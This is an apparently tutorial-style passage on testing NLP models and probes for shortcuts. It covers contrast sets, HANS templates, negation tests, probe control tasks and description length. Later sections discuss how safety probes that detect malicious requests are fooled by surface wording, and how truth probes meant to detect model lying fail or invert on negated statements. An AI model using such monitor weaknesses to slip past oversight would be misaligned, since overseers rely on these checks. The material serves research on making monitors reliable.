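Sentences written for a test can sound artificial, so many researchers edit items from an existing data set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to items from ten data sets. The edits usually changed the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. An edit took one to three minutes for most of the data sets.

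One item in a stance dataset pairs a claim in favour of school uniforms with an argument against it, that uniforms emphasise social divisions. When the editors changed "worn" to "banned" in the claim, the same argument supported it. Because the argument's tone is still negative, the edited item can test whether a stance detector is following sentiment instead of stance.

Gardner and colleagues also measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. A detector that ignores the edited word gives the same answer before and after the edit. With two labels, it gets one of the two items right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0. On the stance collection, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the originals and 85.7% on the edited items, with a consistency of 78.8%. People who took the test scored 91.5% and 90.3%, so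 the edits barely made the items harder for humans. With only 217 edited items, the standard error on the classifier's 85.7% is about 2.4 points, so the drop is weak evidence of a shortcut. Even a perfect score would not have ruled out a shortcut, because a contrast set covers only a few of the possible edits.

Crowd workers can make such edits in larger numbers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to revise 2,500 film reviews and 2,500 SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, without unnecessary changes. For the SNLI pairs, some workers rewrote the hypothesis and others the premise, once for each of the two other labels. Three more workers checked every pair, and about 9% of the data was discarded. The study cost $10,778 in total.

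Rewriting the premise stops cues in the hypothesis from predicting the label, because the same hypothesis then occurs under all three labels. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the original and revised pairs together, it did little better than chance. When they trained BERT on the original pairs alone, its accuracy was more than 30 points lower on pairs with revised premises than on the original pairs.

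Minimal editing controls only for the words the editor leaves unchanged, though, so the changed words can introduce new cues. A small neural network trained on the original film reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised reviews. When trained on the revised reviews, it scored 89.1% on those and 62.5% on the originals, presumably because it had learned the editors' habits. One NLI worker changed "The man has no glasses", a contradiction, to "The man wears glasses", which is entailed, so "no" remains a sign of contradiction.

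### Filling in templates

A template is a sentence frame with empty slots that a program can fill thousands of times. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used 30 templates to build HANS, a well-known test of whether NLI models rely on word overlap. The suspected proxy was the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule gives the right answer for "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and "Tourists helped the lawyer", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Models could have learned the rule from their training data, MultiNLI, where 2,158 pairs supported it and only 261 contradicted it.

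HANS tests three versions of the rule. For each, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and filled each template 1,000 times. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test and then did this on HANS:

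| Where the hypothesis takes its words from | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the premise | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | 98% | 16% |

BERT averaged 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on the others, which shows that it was mostly following the rule. Averaging all six numbers gives 55%, which looks like guessing between two labels. Crowd workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so they found the test hard but didn't make the errors that the rule would cause.

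Adding 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 100%, but the improvement only partly carried over to other sentences. On pairs of comparative sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues where word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had probably learned something about the templates as well as about word order. A detector should therefore be tested on templates that its training data didn't include.

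*UNMASK* (2026) found the same weakness in an ordinarily trained BERT, which scored about 10% on the HANS items where overlap with words anywhere in the premise is misleading. Training against a list of automatically discovered shortcuts raised the score to 54%, but the result varied widely between training runs (±19 points).

Templates give good control over wording but limit variety. A model can also score low because a construction is unfamiliar, so McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data.

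### Replacing words

Most minimal edits test whether a detector's answer changes when the relation changes. Testers can also replace words without changing the label to check that the answer stays the same.

*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) automated this for NLI. The program replaces a word that the premise and hypothesis share with the same new word in both, for instance changing "girl" to "nurse". Language models propose the new words, and the program keeps only those that are at least as probable in context as the original and belong to the same word class. In a final check of 100 new pairs per collection, 91% of the SNLI pairs and at least 98% of the MultiNLI pairs were fluent and kept their label.

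NLI models did about as well on single variants as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues then counted an original as solved only if a model got a certain share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when the required share was about half or lower. Results get worse at stricter settings partly because a model has more chances to make a disqualifying error when it must get more variants right. A model that randomly misclassifies 10% of variants gets 20 out of 20 right only 12% of the time.

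This method deliberately leaves the original cues in place. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI variants, compared with 33% for guessing. A detector can therefore give stable answers throughout the test while relying on a proxy.

Testers can also change the suspected proxy directly. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, did so with VAST, a collection of newspaper comments labelled for their stance on thousands of topics. In its test set, 80% of favourable comments contain more positive than negative words, but only 41% of hostile ones contain more negative than positive words. For each comment, a program replaced random sentiment words with dictionary synonyms of the opposite charge until the majority flipped. A model that relies on sentiment should do worse when the new words clash with the stance and better when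 they fit it. Allaway and McKeown tested a classifier based on BERT and their own model, TGA Net, which also uses information about related topics. These are the F1 scores before and after the swap:

| Stance | New majority | Expected change | BERT | TGA Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | negative | fall | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.67 |
| For | positive | rise | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.70 |
| Against | negative | rise | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
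| Against | positive | fall | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

Seven of the eight changes go in the expected direction, so both models seem to use sentiment words. Allaway and McKeown also conclude that TGA Net relies on them less than BERT does, but the evidence for that is weak. The average shift in the expected direction is 0.028 for TGA Net and 0.033 for BERT, and TGA Net has the largest single drop.

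The small shifts may also understate the reliance, because the swaps were crude and included errors that human raters would have caught. One swap replaced "evidently" with "obviously", which hardly changes the tone, although the word list labels the first word positive and the second negative. Another replaced "something terrible" with "something tremendous", which changes what the comment asserts.

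### When a proxy makes a system look worse

So far the proxies have mostly inflated scores, but they can also make a system appear to get meaning backwards. Frias's August 2026 audit is about *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. Programs compare two texts by the *cosine similarity* of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Some software for AI agents uses a fixed cutoff on this score to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original.

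Negating an instruction usually changes a word or two, while a full paraphrase replaces most of the words. In Frias's data, overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full paraphrases. If a tester simply collects reversals and paraphrases, a score that measures only wording will rate the reversals as more similar every time.

Frias built a test set that separates meaning from wording. Each anchor had four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and similar or different wording. Frias used ten anchors for each of two tasks, judging whether two hypotheses are the same and judging whether a rewrite preserves a constraint, which gave 80 pairs. Frias ran nine encoder configurations (embedding models with particular settings) on both tasks, for a total of 18 cases.

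Frias first imitated the naive test by comparing only the closely worded opposites with the differently worded paraphrases. The AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 cases and at most 0.040 in the others, which made the encoders look wrong on nearly every comparison. Frias then used all four cells and compared only pairs with similar overlap. The AUROC for the same encoders now ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, and the stronger half scored 0.73 or more, so these encoders could partly tell the meanings apart. In the hardest comparison, between reversals and paraphrases that both kept most of the original words, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90.

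The crossed set also allowed a *positive control*, a check that the method can find an effect known to exist. All nine configurations separated similar from different wording with an AUROC of at least 0.975, so a broken set-up does not explain a result near 0.5 for meaning.

Frias made the same mistake during the study. In an early comparison, reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases, and this was briefly a headline claim. But with overlap held constant, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

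None of this shows that the software is reliable, because the texts it processes in use resemble the naive test. One production system, meant to flag rewrites that changed the original meaning, flagged none of 56 that did, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". That pair had a similarity of 0.96, and the system flagged only pairs below 0.60. A crossed set shows what a score responds to, but to estimate how often a system will fail in use, we need items in the proportions that occur there.

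The study is small, with ten pairs per cell and one annotator. One language model under one operator generated the texts. Most of the confidence intervals for meaning at a given level of overlap include chance, so the ranking of the encoders is uncertain. The reversal is better supported. If meaning made no difference, all ten anchors would point the same way with probability 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. This happened in 13 cases, though the cases share anchors and are not independent.

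The audit also changes how we should read earlier results. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a near-paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the headline, and the ninth scored the two equally. But adding "not" keeps all seven of the headline's words, while the paraphrase keeps only five, so the comparison can't show whether the models miss the negation or just give more weight to the wording.

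Training can shift that weight. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding model to place sentences close to cautious versions of themselves and far from negated ones. The similarity of "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On NevIR, a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, the model got both queries right in 41% of pairs, up from 8%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that ignores the difference between two queries ranks the same document first for both, so it always gets one wrong. This is why the original score was below chance, and why consistency can be 0. The training also lowered the model's average score on general retrieval tasks from 43 to 36.

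### How current models do on controlled negation tests

Some small open models now do very well when the test is simple and fully crossed. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) gave models an assumption, such as that John did not visit a place, and a claim, such as that he visited it, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or is undetermined. Either sentence, both or neither could contain "did not". Answering "false" whenever the claim is negated would score 50%, but answering "false" whenever exactly one sentence is negated would score 100%. Doan and colleagues therefore added pairs about different events, for which the answer is "undetermined" regardless of negation.

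Three of seven models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B) scored above 85% on all the tests. The other four stayed below 60% when the events differed. In the hardest version, where only one of three assumptions was relevant, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time. Negating the relevant assumption moved its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as negating an irrelevant one. The main tests used only short sentences with "did not", so they show that these models can combine negation with content, but not that they do so in ordinary text.

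Models do much worse on open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 examples by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks. They then checked whether models changed the answers they had originally gotten right. For example, a model fails if it still answers "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The eight models tested ranged from 37% to 71%.

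Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Some of the repetition may occur because the questions are odd, since a model could treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. But the contrast with Doan and colleagues' results also makes sense if negation competes with a well-known fact in only one of the two tests.

A negation can affect a model's scores even when the model answers wrongly, and a test that records only the final answer would miss that effect. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the scores that models give to a right and a wrong completion. Most models were almost perfect on affirmative prompts, and all were clearly worse on negated ones. The negation still shifted their scores, but often by too little to change which completion scored higher.

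The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix rather than as the word "not". A contradiction detector that passes a crossed test written entirely with "not" could therefore still fail on "unlikely" or "impossible", so the test set should include both forms in every cell.

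## Choosing baselines and controls for a probe

A probe learns from its training data, so a high score can reflect what the probe learned rather than what the language model had computed. Suppose the activations for a pair of sentences about a hotel record only which words occur in each sentence. A large enough probe with enough labelled pairs can still learn that "lovely" in one sentence and "dreadful" in the other usually go with the label "contradiction". More generally, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

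A probe can also succeed by reading something the model did compute, such as sentiment, that correlates with the labels. The best-known control for probes addresses the first problem but does little about this one.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe learns labels that are arbitrary, so that no model could have computed them. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. They built the *control task* in two steps:

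1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Relabel all the sentences, so that a word has its random tag wherever it occurs.

If "room" happens to draw the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get this right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The score is the difference between the two accuracies:

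selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also tested a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task randomly assigned each word one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
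|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| The same, on a model with untrained context layers | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |

The large tagging probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units restored much of its selectivity and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

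Negative selectivity means that a probe learned the arbitrary labels better than the real ones. The probe in the fourth row still got 92.3% of the real labels right, so its negative selectivity doesn't show that they are unreadable, but it does make this accuracy weak evidence about the model. Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is, and choosing among three rules may be easier than finding the right word in a long sentence.

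For a contradiction probe, the tester has to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the last word of the second sentence or the combination of the two adjectives. Few sentence pairs occur twice, so if each pair got its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on new pairs and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 50 points. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) make this kind of choice in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which uses selectivity for 12 tasks. When a task concerns sequences of two or three words, they assign a control label to each sequence rather than to each word.

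Control accuracy also depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the model with untrained context layers, 71.2% on ELMo's first context layer and 65.2% on its second, presumably because word identity becomes harder to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a large drop in control accuracy when it replaced a trained model with a randomly initialised one. Two layers can therefore differ in selectivity because words are easier to recognise in one of them, even if the real labels are equally readable in both.

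### Information and description length

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for small probes. They treat probing as an estimate of the *mutual information* between the label T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly. But the *cross-entropy* of a probe, H_q(T | R), which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, is never lower in expectation. Therefore

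I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The better the probe, the closer this bound is to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe regardless of size.

Pimentel and colleagues' strongest argument is that if different texts never produce identical activations, one could in principle recover the text from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. For contradiction, this means we know before running any experiment that the activations contain all the information the two sentences do about how they are related. This would be true even of an untrained model, provided it kept different texts distinct. We would still need to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, and they acknowledge that they don't have a measure of that.

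In place of control tasks they propose a *control function* c, which reduces the activations to something simpler. The *gain* is the information lost in the reduction:

G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) ≈ H_q(T | c(R)) − H_q(T | R)

In the experiments, the control function c replaced each word's activations with a fixed vector that ignores the rest of the sentence. English part-of-speech tags have an uncertainty of 3.61 bits. Fixed vectors from a tool called fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and activations from a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain cannot be negative, so the −0.13 bits measured in Turkish must come from imperfect probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the error in the gain is small when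 the probe and the baseline fit their data about equally well. The baseline therefore needs as much tuning as the probe.

The gain suits our problem better than random labels do. If c reduces the activations to the sentiment of the two sentences, the gain measures how much information the activations provide about contradiction beyond what sentiment provides.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do try to measure ease of extraction. They imagine that Alice has the labels and the activations, Bob has only the activations, and Alice sends Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, she sends a first batch without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and so on:

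L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i + 1 | activations)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first batch, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i batches. For example, suppose 1,000 pairs with two possible labels are sent in batches of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first batch takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 in the following batches, the total is 207 bits. For a second probe with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the total is 321 bits. Both probes reach 0.95, but the second needs more data to do so.

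The alternative is a *variational code*, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(label | activations)]

Here α is the distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β is from α in bits. A probe that needs many precisely set weights takes more bits to transmit. Both codes are still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as the two standard methods.

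The best evidence for using description length is a case where a probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. But the online code length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first context layer, the real tags had an accuracy of 97.5% and a code length of 96 kilobits, compared with 91.9% and 515 kilobits for the random tags. The code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings.

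A short description length doesn't show that the probe detects contradiction. If the model represents sentiment cleanly, a probe can learn to detect a clash of tone from a few examples, and the description length will be short if the labels follow that clash. Testers can check for this by recomputing the description length with sentiment scores in place of the activations.

### What selectivity misses

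Suppose a contradiction probe scores 0.92 on the real labels and 0.55 on the control labels. Its selectivity of 0.37 is higher than any in the table above. But the same kind of classifier scores 0.90 on these pairs when given only the sentiment of the two sentences, so the probe beats the sentiment baseline by just 0.02.

Selectivity doesn't distinguish a probe that reads sentiment from one that reads contradiction. Both do badly on the control task, because its random labels have no connection with either property. The control task shows that a probe isn't simply memorising words, but neither probe needs to do that.

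The small lead doesn't prove that the probe relies on sentiment, either, since a probe that detects contradiction and makes unrelated errors on 8% of the pairs would also score 92%. A crossed test set would distinguish the two kinds of probe, because one that mostly follows sentiment would fall to about 60% on it, while one that detects contradiction would stay at 92%.

The probe's 0.02 lead may also be due to chance, since it amounts to eight of the 400 test pairs. Suppose only the probe is right on 24 pairs and only the baseline is right on 16. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The gain in information is also small. If each classifier is well calibrated and equally confident on every pair, the sentiment baseline leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe leaves 0.40, a gain of about 0.07 bits.

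*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap in practice. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites the activations of Llama-3-8B as a much longer list of mostly zero values. The probe scored 0.88 on the real tags and 0.54 when each word had a random tag, and they concluded that word identity plays only a minor role. But a probe also scored 0.88 on the model's input embeddings, which represent pieces of words before the model takes any context into account. A probe on the ordinary activations of layer 30 scored 0.92.

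These results are compatible because words with similar grammar tend to have similar input embeddings. A linear probe can learn roughly where nouns lie in the embedding space and recognise most of them without context. Random tags differ even between similar words, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The low control score shows, as Bondielli and colleagues say, that the probe has not just memorised a list, but it does not show that predicting the real tags requires information beyond the word itself.

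### Controls for a structured proxy

To find out whether a probe relies on sentiment or wording, testers need to give a classifier that information and see how far it gets. Other controls remove the information from the probe or from the model:

| Control | What a good result for the probe rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given only sentiment scores | These scores alone explain the result | Other cues, or sentiment that the scores miss |
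| Bag-of-words or n-gram classifier | Familiar words and short phrases explain it | A proxy that extends to new words |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | General topic and tone, as far as the embeddings capture them, explain it | Cues that the embeddings lose |
| The model's input-embedding layer | Word meanings without context explain it | A proxy that depends on context, such as the tone of "not bad" |
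| Untrained copy of the model | The network's structure and the probe's own learning explain it | Anything the model learned in training, including sentiment |
| No sentiment words shared between training and test data | The probe memorised a list of sentiment words | A general representation of sentiment |

A *bag-of-words* classifier uses words but ignores their order, while an *n-gram* classifier also uses short sequences of words. Both are too weak as baselines for sentence pairs unless their features also include the absolute difference in sentiment between the two sentences, as in the data audit, and combinations of words across the pair, such as "lovely" in one sentence and "dreadful" in the other.

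A baseline can also be too weak if it uses the input embeddings only at the last position. If every pair ends in a full stop, that position holds the same vector for all of them, so the baseline can't do better than chance. Averaging the embeddings over each sentence makes the comparison fairer because it includes information from the other words.

A probe can score well even on an untrained copy of a model. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on a version of ELMo with untrained context layers and 97.0% on the second context layer of the trained ELMo. The version with untrained layers kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so anyone reporting this control should specify which parts were reset. Beating the untrained copy is weak evidence that a probe detects a logical relation rather than sentiment. Models also learn about sentiment during training, so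 a probe that reads only sentiment would probably beat it too.

A stricter test of memorising uses different sentiment words in the training and test pairs, such as "lovely" and "dreadful" for training and "delightful" and "miserable" for testing. Running a bag-of-words classifier on the same split is a useful check, because if it still beats guessing, other words predict the labels. A probe that reads a general sentiment value can easily pass the test with new words.

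Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks can be unnecessary when no word appears in both the training and the test data. They use such a split for linear probes that predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. A probe that memorised the training words would learn nothing about the test words, so a control task with random labels would produce chance accuracy. They add that the identity of a word piece doesn't reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

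This is convincing about memorising, but their claim that the results reflect "genuine representation content" leaves open which content. Longer words have more room for repeated letters, so a probe that reads word length could predict the count better than chance, even for new words. A baseline given only word length would show how much of the probe's performance length explains.

### Probes for malicious requests

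Text baselines have cast doubt on the use of probes to detect malicious requests to a language model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that separated a collection of malicious requests from a collection of ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy. A naive Bayes classifier that used only words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and usually more than 95%.

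That comparison doesn't show how the probes work, since two methods can both get nearly everything right for different reasons. In a more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious requests while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The requests were now benign, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them correctly. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests to change their form as well, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Single words also mattered, as the probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

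The probes also made the opposite error, missing malicious requests from new collections. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models, using ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious examples and Alpaca instructions as the ordinary ones. These probes detected between 0% and 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another malicious collection. They may have learned to tell questions from instructions, which would separate the training collections well but fail on malicious requests phrased as instructions. An AUROC or accuracy from the original collections would not have revealed the problem, whatever cue the probes used.

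### Queries with misleading wording

Probes can also do clearly better than text baselines. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. The text baselines were a bag-of-words classifier, an n-gram classifier and a classifier on sentence embeddings, all trained on the same 1,600 requests as the probes.

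Choo and colleagues also tested the probes and the baselines on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. These are the results for the probes on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Probes | Text baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, all three labels right | 94.02% | 83.26% to 85.98% |
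| Misleading requests, targeted label right | 79.09% | 61.82% to 62.27% |
| Misleading requests, all three labels right | 60.45% | 35.91% to 38.64% |

The probes' lead over these baselines on all three labels grew from 8 points to about 22 when the wording became misleading, so the probes must use something the baselines don't capture. But the probes' accuracy fell by more than 33 points, which suggests that they also rely partly on wording.

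The probes' lead over the best baseline varies by property. On whether something changes, the probes scored 97% and the best baseline 79%. On the other two properties, the probes beat the best baseline by six requests out of 77 and eight out of 70. The clearest lead is on the label closest to the wording, since its annotation rule depends on explicit verbs such as "book". The result is still evidence that the probes do more than match a simple word list, but it is weaker evidence that they detect an abstract property.

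### When the baseline is uncertain

The baseline score that a probe has to beat is itself an estimate. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) addresses this in a study of benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. One test for contamination is to train a probe to separate the suspect questions from questions the model is thought not to have seen. But if the two sets differ in date or topic, a classifier with no access to the model can separate them too, and Braun notes that this is the case for several widely used test sets.

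Braun requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. The probe counts as evidence only if it separates the sets better than that classifier does. In tests on real models, the accuracy of this surface baseline varied between layers, by up to 29.1 points in one comparison, so a single baseline for the whole model would have been wrong.

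The correction for this was unstable. Braun repeated it with different random splits of the data in four tests of deliberately contaminated models. Across splits, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution used to judge significance. When Braun accounted for this variation, the study's only significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745, and Braun did not conclude that any model was contaminated. The strict control prevented a poorly supported claim, but it also failed to confirm contamination that was known to exist in some of the models.

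The sentiment-only baseline's score of 0.90 in the illustrative case has the same weakness. With another split of the pairs, it might be 0.88 or 0.92, which is enough to double the probe's lead or erase it. Testers should train both the probe and the baseline on each of several splits and report how much the difference between their scores varies.

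## Testing truth probes under negation and reversed correlations

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If the probe is linear, the direction it learns is called a *truth direction*. Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a model asserts something that its activations represent as false. Truth probes are also the best-studied example of probes that may track a correlate of their target, because truth is easy to label and adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value.

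Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a set of published probes that had seemed to work well. They ran true and false statements about seven subjects, such as animals, cities and companies, through the model LLaMA 30B. They then trained small neural networks on the activations for six subjects and tested them on the seventh. Nearly all of the statements were affirmative, so they also wrote negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three late layers of the model:

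| Subject of the test | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training that included some negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%. Five of the six probes in the third column did worse than that.

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative version of every test statement to the training data, along with negated statements about the other subject. The probes still did little better than guessing, so Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

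### Three properties that "not" separates

A single fact gives four sentences:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Does it contain "not"? | Is it true without the "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | yes | no | yes |
| "The city of Paris is in Australia." | no | no | no |
| "The city of Paris is not in France." | no | yes | yes |
| "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | yes | yes | no |

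The last column shows whether the un-negated statement is true. In these sentences, that is the same as whether the two places belong together, which a model could pick up from how often their names occur together. The column matches the sentence's truth in every affirmative sentence and is the opposite in every negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences therefore has no examples that distinguish the sentence's truth from whether the places belong together.

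Each property leaves a different pattern of scores:

| What the probe follows | AUROC on affirmative sentences | AUROC on negated sentences | AUROC on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presence of "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truth of the un-negated statement | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The pooled score can't distinguish the second row from the third, so testers should report affirmative and negated sentences separately.

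A probe could score perfectly on both tests and still track something that only correlates with truth. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe Levinstein and Herrmann's worry that a probe might track what people commonly believe. Negating a statement usually also reverses whether people believe it, so a probe for common belief would pass the negation test. To detect such a probe, testers would need to include popular misconceptions and little-known facts.

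### Why a probe can invert

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failure on negated sentences. They found that true and false statements separate along one direction when affirmative and along another when negated. Both directions lie in the same plane, and a probe trained on one kind of sentence learns only the direction for that kind.

We can work out from this when a probe will fail and when it will invert. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations h contain two signals:

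h = t g + t p d

Here g is a general truth direction, and d is a direction whose link with truth depends on grammatical polarity. The product *tp* is the truth of the un-negated statement. In affirmative sentences *p* is +1, so

h = t (g + d)

A simple probe takes the difference between the average true and the average false activations as its weights. Trained on affirmative sentences, it therefore learns w = g + d, up to a constant factor. In negated sentences *p* is −1, so h = t (g − d), and the probe's score is

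w · h = t (g + d) · (g − d) = t (|g|² − |d|²)

This holds whatever the angle between g and d, because the cross terms cancel. If g is longer than d, the probe still ranks true statements above false ones, but with a weaker signal. If they are the same length, the probe performs at chance. If d is longer, the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

For example, let g = (1, 0) and d = (0, 2). The probe learns the weights (1, 2). A true affirmative sentence has the activations (1, 2) and scores 1 + 4 = 5, while a false one scores −5. A true negated sentence has the activations (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one scores +3.

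Real activations also contain noise, and a probe trained by another method may weight the two directions differently. The word "not" itself also changes the activations, which shifts the scores of all negated sentences by a similar amount. This shift doesn't affect their ranking, but it can push most of them to the same side of the probe's threshold and bring accuracy closer to 50%. It may be one reason Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored around 40% on negated statements rather than close to 0%.

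Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the inversion in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and the negated truth directions was −0.415, which means they point partly in opposite directions. If the two are equally long, the formula above gives

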